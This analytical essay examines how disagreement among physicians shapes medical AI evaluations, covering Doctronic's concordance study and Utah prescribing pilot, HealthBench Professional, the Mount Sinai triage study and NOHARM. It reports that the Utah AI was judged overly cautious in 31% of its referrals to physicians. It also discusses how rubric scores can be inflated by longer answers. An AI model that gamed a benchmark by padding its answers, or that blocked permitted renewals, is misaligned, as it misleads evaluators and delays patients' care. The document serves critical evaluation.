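A developer can also train a model to predict each expert's verdict separately. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran tested this in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), mostly on judgments about offensive language and emotion. Their models predicted the majority's view at least as well as models trained only on majority votes, and better indicated where people would disagree. Keeping individual opinions therefore doesn't have to make the combined verdict worse.

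The method needs experts who differ in consistent ways. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) found such differences among five people who labelled political tweets. The most frequent dissenter disagreed with the majority of the others up to twelve times as often as the least frequent, and these habits were stable across contexts. Consistent dissent could reflect a distinct point of view or a persistent misunderstanding of the instructions, so someone would still have to ask the dissenter why. In HealthBench, it made little difference which physician gave a verdict. Models of individual doctors might therefore add little there, unless the doctors' averages hide differences on particular kinds of question.

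Once a system can predict individual verdicts, its user can choose whose verdicts count. In the system Gordon and colleagues describe in *Jury Learning* (2022), the user specifies the make-up of a jury, and the model predicts how its members would vote. When people who work on such systems chose juries to judge toxic comments, their choices changed 14% of the outcomes. A hospital could similarly choose a jury of emergency physicians, and a small law firm could choose lawyers who advise tenants.

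But the choice of jury can also determine the result. If the same two doctors dissent on all 40 splits, a jury of those two and one of their colleagues would give System B 100% and System A 60%, reversing the original scores. A vendor that can select the jury after seeing the votes can pick one that favors its system, so a buyer should either choose the jury or know that the vendor chose it before the test.

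### The case for one answer

A product does have to give an answer. A patient who asks whether to go to hospital tonight can't act on a three-to-two vote, and a client hires a lawyer for advice rather than a survey of the profession. If a system attached every minority opinion to every answer, users would find it tiring and could easily ignore its warnings.

Some dissent also comes from error. If the two dissenting doctors had overlooked the same line in the patient's notes each time, System A's score of 100% and System B's score of 60% would be correct. Publishing the votes without the reasons would then make a mistake look like a reasonable alternative.

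Much of what models learn from rubrics is undisputed. When the model in Harvey's project with Applied Compute learned to produce the requested document, give exact figures and stick to the source files, it met about 500 criteria that it had previously failed. Few lawyers would object to any of this. Filtering criteria by agreement can also help. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, training on criteria that all three models supported gave a HealthBench Hard score of 32.7, compared with 23.6 to 26.0 for criteria from a single model. The higher score suggests that shared criteria contain fewer mistakes, but each score comes from only one training run, and the agreement is between models rather than doctors.

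Even so, majority vote is not always the best way to reach one answer, because it ignores how bad each mistake would be. If two of five doctors would send a patient with chest pain to hospital and the other three would let him wait until morning, a vendor might reasonably follow the two, since an unnecessary trip does much less harm than an untreated heart attack. The vendor would then be applying a rule about risk, and a buyer would need to know that rule to understand what "aligned with physicians" meant.

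## What does it show when an AI matches doctors in 99 percent of cases?

Doctronic's 99.2% figure comes from comparing the AI's treatment plan for each patient with one clinician's plan, not a panel's. The clinician received the AI's notes before the appointment, and a language model judged whether the two plans matched. The result shows that the plans rarely contradicted each other, but it doesn't show that a clinician who hadn't seen the AI's notes would have chosen the same treatment.

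### How the study counted a match

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compares AI and clinician notes from 500 consecutive urgent-care visits in the first week of March 2025. Patients first described their symptoms to Doctronic's AI in a text chat. The AI wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A physician or other qualified clinician then spoke to the patient by video and wrote a second note. All eight authors own shares in Doctronic.

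The model grader was an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4.0. The paper prints the grader's instructions in full, and they are lenient. Two treatment plans counted as consistent if their core approach was similar, even if the drugs differed. They could also match if only one plan ordered a test before treatment, or if one included everything in the other and added more. Plans counted as inconsistent if their approaches were fundamentally different, for example if one recommended painkillers and the other immediate surgery.

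These rules favour an AI that writes long plans. In the published examples, Doctronic's AI listed treatments for several possible diagnoses, so if a clinician treated any one of them, the AI's plan could include everything in the clinician's plan.

One example is a 41-year-old woman with a sore throat. The AI's top diagnosis was a viral infection, and it recommended a strep test, with antibiotics if the test was positive. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just had strep, diagnosed strep and decided to treat it, without mentioning a test. The grader counted the treatment plans as aligned. But the clinician's written plan was to go over the "plan of care from intake" with the patient. That was apparently the AI's plan, so the two could hardly have differed.

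The rules for matching diagnoses were also loose. They give "leg swelling" and deep vein thrombosis, a potentially dangerous blood clot, as an example of two consistent diagnoses. But a clinician who wrote only "leg swelling" might have missed the clot.

The grader was sometimes stricter than its instructions required. Both notes on a man who had trouble swallowing called for an endoscopy and daily acid-reducing medicine, but the grader marked the treatment plans as inconsistent. This was one of four failures in the study, so the 99.2% could have been slightly higher.

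The same grader also scored how similarly a physician would understand the patient's condition from the two notes, and the average was 6.1 out of 10. In its instructions, 4 to 6 means "moderate differences" and 7 to 9 means very close, so the notes differed more than the headline figure suggests.

A physician reviewed only the cases where the leading diagnoses didn't match. The paper reports 97 of these, although its count of 405 matches out of 500 cases leaves 95. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine, judged the diagnoses to be really the same in 36, and couldn't tell which was better in 17. The paper's abstract calls the diagnoses in both of the last two groups equivalent, although the physician judged them to be the same in only the 36.

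This physician could tell which notes were the AI's, although Doctronic tells readers that the evaluators "didn't know which notes came from which source". Hayat and colleagues report that blinding proved impractical because the AI's notes were so uniform that the reviewer recognised them within a few pairs. Knowing the source may have shifted the count of 35 to nine in either direction.

Reviewing only the mismatches also meant that the physician could raise the match rate but not lower it. Counting the 36 identical diagnoses as matches would raise the rate from 81% to about 88%. Some of the 405 matches may also have been wrong, but the physician didn't check them. While developing the instructions, the researchers had people check the grader on a random sample of notes, but the paper doesn't report how often those people agreed with the grader.

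### One clinician as the yardstick

Suppose each patient has one correct diagnosis, clinicians find it for 90 out of 100 patients, and an AI agrees with the clinicians on 81. If the clinicians' ten mistakes are all among the 19 disagreements, and the AI diagnoses those ten patients correctly, it is right for 91 patients. If the ten mistakes are all among the 81 agreements, the AI shares them and is also wrong in every disagreement, so it is right for only 71. An 81% match rate is therefore compatible with an AI that is slightly better than the clinicians or much worse.

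Some disagreements don't involve a mistake. In one of the 17 undecided cases, the choice was between contact dermatitis and a mild skin infection, and the reviewer thought either could reasonably come first.

If matching plans were always both right or both wrong, a match rate of 99.2% would put the AI's accuracy within 0.8 percentage points of the clinicians'. By the same arithmetic as before, if the clinicians were right 90% of the time, the AI would be right between 89.2% and 90.8% of the time. But under the study's rules, a plan with a strep test can match a plan without one, even when only one of them is good care. A looser definition of a match therefore raises the match rate but makes it weaker evidence of the AI's accuracy.

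The clinicians could also see the AI's notes, which further weakens the conclusion. If a busy clinician accepts a wrong diagnosis from the AI, the error counts as a match. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but also point out that clinicians could gather more information than the AI had, which would have produced some honest disagreements.

For comparison, they cite a study of K Health's AI in 461 virtual urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai, where the AI's recommendations matched the clinicians' in 56.8% of cases. A concordance figure means little without its definition of a match. The two studies used different definitions and had different patients, so the comparison doesn't show that Doctronic's AI is better.

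The study has no figure for how often two clinicians would have matched each other. Doctronic could measure this by having two clinicians see the same patients without the AI's notes and having the same grader compare their plans under the same rules. If the clinicians also matched 99% of the time, the AI's plans would differ from a clinician's no more often than another clinician's would. If they matched only 90% of the time, the length of the AI's plans and the fact that the clinicians had read them would probably explain much of the AI's 99.2%.

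Without recruiting new patients, the grader could also compare the AI's plan for one patient with a clinician's plan for another patient who had the same complaint. If plans for different patients with sinusitis nearly always match, a match for the same patient is weak evidence that the AI took that patient's details into account.

Which clinicians the AI matched also matters. Doctronic says in *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* that it outsourced its physicians when it launched its clinic in January 2025 and soon found that this wouldn't meet its expectations. The study took place two months after the launch. If those physicians took part, the AI matched doctors whom the company later replaced. But Doctronic's complaint was that they were suited to urgent care rather than long-term care, so they may have been a fair comparison for this study.

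### From urgent care to prescription renewals

Doctronic cited the 81% and 99.2% figures in its application to run a pilot in Utah, where a state office can temporarily waive rules for companies testing AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, includes the company's proposal. Doctronic says there that the study shows the AI's "accuracy", although Hayat and colleagues wrote that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy".

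The AI also does a different job in the pilot. It renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants, but can't start a new drug or change a dose. Deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner is different from diagnosing a sore throat, so even a high match rate in the urgent-care study was weak evidence for the pilot.

Utah sensibly required a new test. Under the agreement, physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before the renewal reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the renewal reaches the pharmacy, and then they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. News reports describe these stages differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would make the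 first stage much longer. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a check on 10% of cases.

The agreement calls for "benchmarks" for how often the AI matches physicians but sets no pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion, another company renewing prescriptions in the state, to reach more than 98% agreement in the first stage and more than 99% in the second.

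Utah published Doctronic's results for the first five months in May 2026. According to the state's data sheet, as quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% to a physician, who considered this appropriate in 69% of cases and overly cautious in 31%. For every 1,000 requests, that gives:

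| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician did not agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Pass to a physician | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| All requests | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

Physicians therefore endorsed about 85% of the AI's decisions (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). This is lower than the 91%, but it isn't a good measure of safety either, because it counts two different kinds of disagreement equally. In the 87 overly cautious cases, a patient had to wait for a doctor. In the other 65, the AI would have renewed a prescription when the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result.

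A system that approved every renewal would have agreed with the physicians in about 74% of cases (655 + 87 out of 1,000), assuming they would have renewed the 87 prescriptions on which they thought the AI was too cautious. Doctronic's AI did 11 percentage points better. On the same assumption, kappa is about 0.61, which is respectable, although the physicians were reviewing the AI's decisions rather than making their own.

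### Where the 97% comes from

When a reviewing physician wanted more information before a renewal, a second physician looked at the case. Fierce Healthcare also reports that 97% of the AI's recommended renewals were considered appropriate by at least one of the two. The second physician therefore sided with the AI on about six of the nine renewals in every 100 that the first had questioned.

Nothing in the published results indicates that a second physician checked the 91% that the first one approved. If the two physicians were equally likely to be the one who raised a concern, the second would have questioned about another six in every 100. The same renewals would then support three different figures:

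| Rule for counting a renewal as appropriate | Share of the AI's renewals |
|---|---|
| Either physician approves | 97% |
| One physician approves | 91% |
| Both physicians approve | about 85% |

The last figure is a rough estimate that assumes the first physician didn't influence the second. But it shows that asking for a second opinion only when a doctor disagrees with the AI can only raise the agreement rate. Even the 97% would fall short of the threshold Utah set for Legion, if the state counted agreement the same way.

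The State of Utah's presentation *Healthcare AI* partly makes the comparison that the urgent-care study lacked. It says that clinicians agreed with the AI "as often as they agree with each other", but gives no numbers. By the estimate above, two physicians would agree on about 88% of the AI's recommended renewals (both would approve 85% and both would question 3%), so the claim is plausible. The claim would be more informative if Utah published how many cases two physicians had judged independently, including cases where the first agreed with the AI.

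Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. If there were 250 requests, for example, about 180 would have been recommended renewals, and chance alone could move the 91% by about four points either way. Utah has started an independent review.

### What agreement cannot detect

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot in a 20 April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that a clinician must reassess the patient at each refill, and that patients who keep renewing without this may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that the Board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Doctronic's proposal had presented the pilot as an opportunity for the Board to learn. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the Board, told the Associated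 Press that members were in effect told they had no say (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, wrote to the Board on 25 June that the reported concordance rates do not, "standing alone, establish that the tool is safe for independent clinical use". It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, contributes to medication errors, or works less well for some groups of patients.

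The review method supports this objection, because the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient taking a blood-pressure drug has started to feel faint when standing up, but doesn't mention it in the chat. The AI recommends renewal, the physician reads the same record and agrees, and the results count this as a success. A physician who spoke to the patient might have discovered the problem, but a review of the record can't show how often that would happen.

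The College also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. In this pilot, that bias would lead physicians to approve renewals they might otherwise have questioned, which would raise the agreement rate. One test would be to give some physicians the patient's answers without the AI's decision and see whether they approve fewer renewals.

### The replies from Utah and Doctronic

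Utah refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that medical professionals reviewed the plans before launch and that the state adopted many of their suggestions. It adds that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician reviewed every refill decision. That is a reasonable defence of the first stage, but it doesn't answer the College's concern about the later stages, when physicians no longer approve renewals in advance.

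The state also invited the Board to examine the concordance rates and has since set up a joint working group with it. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as posing from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later stages.

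Doctronic's best argument, made in its proposal, is that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Its AI has to ask about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health each time. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. If renewals are as cursory as the company suggests, its AI could be safer than current practice and still fall short of the reassessment the Board describes.

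The agreement rates can't settle this, because they compare the AI with a physician reading its notes rather than with how Utah's doctors normally handle refills. A better comparison would follow similar patients under AI renewal and under the usual process, and count side effects, missed laboratory tests and gaps in treatment. It would also need to cover what happens after the renewal. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Doctronic doesn't alert the patient's usual doctor, although it sends the renewal to Surescripts, a prescription database that doctors' record systems can consult.

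Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians thought it was too cautious. This would probably raise the agreement rate, but the AI might also approve some cases that it now rightly passes to a physician. In its data sheet, Utah calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it is in no hurry to reduce it.

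In July 2026, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills, according to ABC News. About a month later, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first stage, with a physician reviewing every decision. Utah has meanwhile widened the programme by approving three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October. The agreement's initial 12-month term ran until 24 October and can be extended once by up to 12 months.

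## Can an AI outperform doctors on one panel's test and fail another panel's?

OpenAI's products did both in 2026. In February, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, reported that ChatGPT Health had underestimated the urgency of 52% of medical emergencies. In April, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT for Clinicians had outscored doctors by 59.0 to 43.7 on HealthBench Professional. Physicians set the standard in both tests. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the products and the questions were different. But doctors also disagree about what a good answer is, which affects both figures.

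### How ChatGPT beat the doctors

HealthBench Professional covers three things clinicians use chatbots for: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations and the rubrics, and OpenAI says the process included "multi-stage physician adjudication", according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*. For comparison, OpenAI asked physicians to answer questions in their own specialty, with unlimited time and internet access.

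These conditions were generous to the doctors, since few working doctors have unlimited time. The test also included many cases chosen to expose weaknesses in AI models, which probably helped the doctors too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. If "hardest" meant hardest for AI, this would have lowered the AI's score more than the doctors'. Selecting cases this way makes the AI's lead more impressive, but it also means neither score measures the quality of everyday answers.

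The 15.3-point lead over the doctors is a result for one product rather than AI in general. GPT-5.4 on its own scored 48.1, only 4.4 points above the doctors, so about 70% of the lead came with the clinical version. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, level with the doctors, and xAI's Grok 4.2 scored 36.1.

OpenAI's general models have since overtaken the clinical version. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports scores of 51.8 for GPT-5.5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra, but no new score for doctors.

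### What the doctors lost points for

The doctors' score of 43.7 is the share of points they earned on other doctors' rubrics, after any adjustments, not the share of their answers that were right. A doctor can lose points by making a mistake, disagreeing with a criterion, or leaving out something that seemed too obvious to mention.

In an invented example, a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. A doctor thinks only six of them matter, covers all six and scores 60%. An AI writes a longer answer that meets eight criteria but misses one of the doctor's six, and it scores 80%. If the doctor had written the rubric with just those six criteria, the doctor would have scored 100% and the AI 83%. The rubric's authors may be right that the other four criteria matter, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

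There is evidence that these rubrics reward coverage. In the original HealthBench, nearly 40% of the criteria concerned completeness, which was also the quality most closely related to a model's overall score, according to BiopharmaTrend's *OpenAI introduces open benchmark to assess AI performance in realistic healthcare scenarios*. OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers have more chances to satisfy criteria and that developers could raise scores by lengthening answers without making them more useful. It therefore adjusts its scores for length. For HealthBench Professional the adjustment is:

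adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the length adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked first before the adjustment, ahead of GPT-6 Astra by 58.7 to 56.9, but Astra ranked first after it, by 58.3 to 57.0.

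Length alone probably doesn't explain why the doctors lost. At the rate OpenAI uses to adjust for length, an answer 2,000 characters longer than a doctor's would gain about six points, well short of the 15.3-point gap. But the adjustment counts every character equally. A doctor who omits a warning because any colleague would know it loses the points for that criterion and gets back only a fraction of a point for brevity.

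GPT-6 Astra's other scores suggest that disagreement among physicians may also affect results. It scored 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that several physicians validated, but 58.3 on the full HealthBench. The consensus criteria may be easier, so the gap doesn't prove that physicians disagreed about the points the model missed. But OpenAI believes the best models are approaching the full test's "noise ceiling", above which higher scores mostly reflect noise. If that ceiling is near 58, readers should not treat 100 as an ideal doctor's score.

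OpenAI's June comparison, in which a separate panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above doctors, relied less on a fixed list of criteria. OpenAI reports that across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or needed referrals less often than the doctors did, and less often failed to ask for missing context. Most doctors would count those as faults, so this is better evidence of superiority than a rubric score. But the panel again judged completeness, among other qualities, and OpenAI doesn't report how often panel members agreed.

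### The emergencies ChatGPT Health missed

The Mount Sinai researchers wanted to know whether ChatGPT Health would tell someone with an emergency to go to hospital. They wrote 60 scenarios in 21 specialties, and three physicians set the correct urgency for each, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers then varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles such as having no insurance. They tested 16 versions of each scenario and collected 960 responses, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

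ChatGPT Health handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well. But in one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation and still advised the patient to wait. It also displayed alerts directing users to a suicide crisis line more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they planned to harm themselves.

The 52% figure comes from only four of the 60 scenarios. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that only these four had "emergency department now" as their sole correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In each pair, one scenario included measurements such as test results, and the other gave only symptoms and history. The four scenarios produced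 64 responses, of which 33 (51.6%) were not urgent enough, and 28 of those 33 were for asthma.

### Did the format cause the failures?

Under the original prompt, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. It had to use only the information in the message and could not ask questions. In March 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that this format, not the models' ability, caused the failures.

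Their first experiment seemed to support them. They gave an asthma case of their own to five models 25 times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended it 4 times when picking a letter and 25 times in its own words, and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and 25 times. Two Claude models recommended it all 25 times in both formats.

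The researchers then ran a more faithful test, using the 60 original scenarios and six models, and the effect reversed. In this table, "patient's wording" means a version rewritten to read like an ordinary message, with the facts unchanged:

| Question and form of answer | Correct urgency, all 60 scenarios | Not urgent enough, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
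| Original wording, own words | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, own words | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Models that had to choose a letter now did better on the emergencies, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn their general claim that natural conversation improves the models' performance. They now argue that the format can greatly improve or worsen the result.

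Much of the 50% comes from converting the models' written answers to letters on the scale. Every one of those answers counted as a C, although the models typically told the patient to be seen the same day. For the symptoms-only ketoacidosis scenario, they advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't test. The scale has no level for "today", so the two AI graders had to choose between an emergency visit and a wait of a day or two. They usually chose the wait because they were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it.

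About 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital conditional on something the patient would have to check or report. In a real conversation the patient could reply, and the advice might change. But a patient might stop reading after "get seen today", so some conditional answers might not end safely. The models also wrote new answers for each format, so the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it.

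### One answer key, two opinions

The answer key is also open to dispute. A physician on the research team, who has worked in emergency departments and telephone triage, reviewed a sample of the AI's answers without seeing the graders' verdicts. The physician's choice of urgency fell within the answer key's range in only six of 15 contested cases. The physician also disagreed that the asthma patient, who could speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, needed to go to the emergency department immediately.

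This disagreement alone could change the overall failure rate. If the answer key had also accepted care within 24 to 48 hours for asthma, nearly all of the 28 asthma failures would have counted as correct. With the same advice, ChatGPT Health would then have failed in about five of 64 responses, or 8% instead of 52%.

There are good reasons not to replace the original key with this physician's opinion. Three physicians set the key from published guidelines, while this physician was a co-author of the reply and judged a sample the team had chosen for its difficulty. Part of ChatGPT Health's failure also seems real. On the asthma scenario with measurements, the six other models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs of the original prompt. ChatGPT Health advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in the same version, and its answers were not urgent enough in 13 of the scenario's 16 versions. The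 other models answered in the same format, so format can't explain that difference.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in Australia, where they work. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often the product misses emergencies, and none about its suicide alerts.

A larger study of psychiatric cases found the opposite tendency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 112 scenarios and made it choose from four levels of urgency. The chatbots underestimated 5.5% of emergencies, and 97% of their errors overstated the urgency. A forced choice therefore doesn't always make a chatbot underestimate urgency. However, the messages contained every fact needed to judge the urgency, which real patients seldom provide.

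Fifty clinicians rated the same scenarios, and pairs of clinicians chose the same urgency level only 63% of the time. At least three-quarters of the raters agreed on a level for just 62 of the 112 scenarios. When Weilnhammer and colleagues identified emergencies by clear clinician ratings instead of the researchers' own labels, the share of emergencies underestimated rose from 5.5% to 8.1%. The increase is modest, but many of the less urgent cases had no single level that most clinicians would defend.

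### AI that beats doctors and still risks harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found both that AI outscored doctors and that its advice could be dangerous. The test has 100 cases in ten specialties, based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers altered the cases to protect patients' identities and listed actions a doctor might take in each, 4,249 in total. Three physicians from a panel of 29 independently rated each action on a nine-point scale.

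An action is rated 9 if omitting it could cause severe harm and 1 if taking it could cause severe harm. In the latest results, mostly from tests in May and June 2026, the AI systems' advice risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a vital test. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. These figures come from comparing the advice with a rubric, and no patient received the advice.

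Wu and colleagues also had 101 US doctors, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine, write plans for six cases each. The doctors could use GPT-5.4 for some cases and no AI for others. Access to AI improved their scores, but the doctors who used it still scored below many AI systems working alone.

This partly supports OpenAI's superiority claim, because a panel that OpenAI did not choose also preferred the AI's answers. But the doctors in this study were generalists answering questions that other generalists had found hard enough to send to a specialist, while OpenAI's doctors worked in their own fields. An AI could answer cardiology questions better than a family doctor but no better than a cardiologist.

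The scoring also makes it harder to blame the doctors' brevity. Wu and colleagues used an F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of recommended actions that were appropriate, with recall (R), the share of appropriate actions that the answer included:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Both shares give a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24. Suppose a case has one vital action, worth 24, and six minor ones, worth 1 each. A doctor who recommends only the vital action has a recall of 24/30 and, with perfect precision, an F1 of 0.89. An AI that lists the six minor actions but misses the vital one has an F1 of 0.33. A short answer can therefore score well if it includes the vital action, but the doctors still scored lower.

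The researchers acknowledge, however, that many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which doctors and AI systems may not have treated as part of the task, even though the instructions asked for complete answers. The AI grader also often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it. Excluding any one category of action, such as counselling, from the scoring made little difference to how the AI systems ranked.

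The doctors also omitted many appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had shown them. Wu and colleagues treat this as a missed opportunity, and adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the doctors' plans would have raised their scores. But in some cases a doctor may have read a suggestion and decided that the patient didn't need it, and the scores don't distinguish those decisions from oversights.

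### Agreement about the action, disagreement about the harm

The NOHARM panel seems to have been unusually united, with concordant ratings for 95.5% of the actions its members considered appropriate or inappropriate. But ratings counted as concordant even if they differed by up to two points, as 7, 8 and 9 do. A 7 means that omitting the action risks mild harm, an 8 moderate harm and a 9 severe harm. Three physicians who gave those ratings would all recommend the action, but they would disagree about the harm from omitting it, which is what the study's headline result measures.

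Wu and colleagues handled this cautiously by counting an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way. If only two did, the error went into a lower category. Under a majority rule, the rates of severe harm would have been the same or higher. The strict grader pushed the rates up by counting implied steps as omissions. It isn't clear which effect was larger, so a buyer should trust the differences between systems more than any single rate.

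One of the study's examples shows how a judgment about values can enter a safety score. A woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and involving her oncologist and an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a cautious second attempt as reasonable, partly because of her wishes and the lack of alternatives. The study presents GPT-5.5's answer, which cited guidance to stop the drug after such a reaction, as the stronger one. Another doctor might accept more risk for a patient with few options left, but would probably still want the specialists involved first.

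### Where the opposite verdicts come from

The three main tests differ in almost every respect:

| | HealthBench Professional | ChatGPT Health triage study | NOHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | ChatGPT for Clinicians, with GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT Health, early 2026 | 20 general models and 4 clinical tools |
| Task | Help a clinician with care, writing or research | Tell a patient how urgently to seek care | Answer a doctor's question to a specialist |
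| Form of answer | Free text | One of four letters, with an explanation | Free text |
| Standard | Physicians' rubrics | Urgency set by three physicians | Actions rated by 29 physicians |
| Doctors compared | Specialists in their own field | None | Generalists |
| Main result | AI 59.0, doctors 43.7 | 52% of emergencies underestimated | Potential severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases |

The choice of measure explains much of the apparent contradiction. A claim that an AI beats doctors compares average scores, and a system can average higher than doctors while making a dangerous mistake in one kind of case. The triage study compared ChatGPT Health with an answer key, not with doctors who took the same test. Doctors might also have missed some of the emergencies, given how often the clinicians in the psychiatric study disagreed. The 52% is therefore compatible with OpenAI's claim to have beaten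 doctors, but the score of 59.0 doesn't show that a patient can rely on ChatGPT Health in an emergency.

Differences between the systems matter just as much. NOHARM tested every system on the same cases, with the same panel and definition of harm, yet the worst system's rate of potential severe harm was more than eight times the best system's. Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health within weeks of its launch in January 2026. The two products and their models may have differed enough that a single panel would have reached opposite verdicts on them.

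Format had a large effect on the four emergency scenarios, moving the failure rate between 17% and 50%, but little effect on the 60 scenarios as a whole. The effect on the emergency scenarios is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 52%, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT Health did worse than other models on the same prompt.

The disagreements between doctors remain, and changing the format or testing a newer model would not settle them. The clearest is over whether the asthma patient needed an emergency department immediately. That disagreement alone could change the headline figure from 52% to about 8%. Doctors also disagree about how complete an answer to a colleague should be, which affects how far an AI can outscore them, and about how much harm an omission would do.

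A vendor could measure how much a panel's preferences affect the result by having two panels independently write rubrics for the same cases, then grading the same answers from doctors and the AI against both. If the AI won under both rubrics, its advantage would not depend on one panel's preferences. If the doctors won under one, the vendor could truthfully claim only that its system had beaten doctors by the other panel's standard.

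## Whose rules does the AI follow when professional bodies contradict each other?

An AI can follow official medical guidelines and still contradict the main professional body in the field. In the United States, a parent might ask whether a healthy one-year-old should have a COVID-19 vaccine. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents children's doctors, recommends it, but the federal government's vaccine schedule leaves the decision to the parent and the child's clinician. An AI that gives either answer can truthfully claim to follow medical guidelines.

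Adding experts to a panel gives a better estimate of what the profession thinks when individual doctors disagree about an AI's answer. It wouldn't resolve a disagreement between institutions, because every doctor on the panel can cite a current document, and a vote mainly shows which institution the panel's members trust.

### US vaccine advice since 2025

The AAP's schedule and the federal one used to be nearly identical. In late 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, stopped recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. In January 2026 it cut its routine recommendations for all children from 17 vaccinations to 11. *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) lists the six it dropped: COVID-19, flu, hepatitis A, hepatitis B, rotavirus and RSV, a respiratory virus. Children at high risk would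 still get these vaccines, and parents of other children could choose them after talking to a doctor. The AAP responded with its own schedule, which still recommends routine vaccination against 18 diseases, according to HealthDay's *Trump Signs Order Calling For Fewer Childhood Vaccines*.

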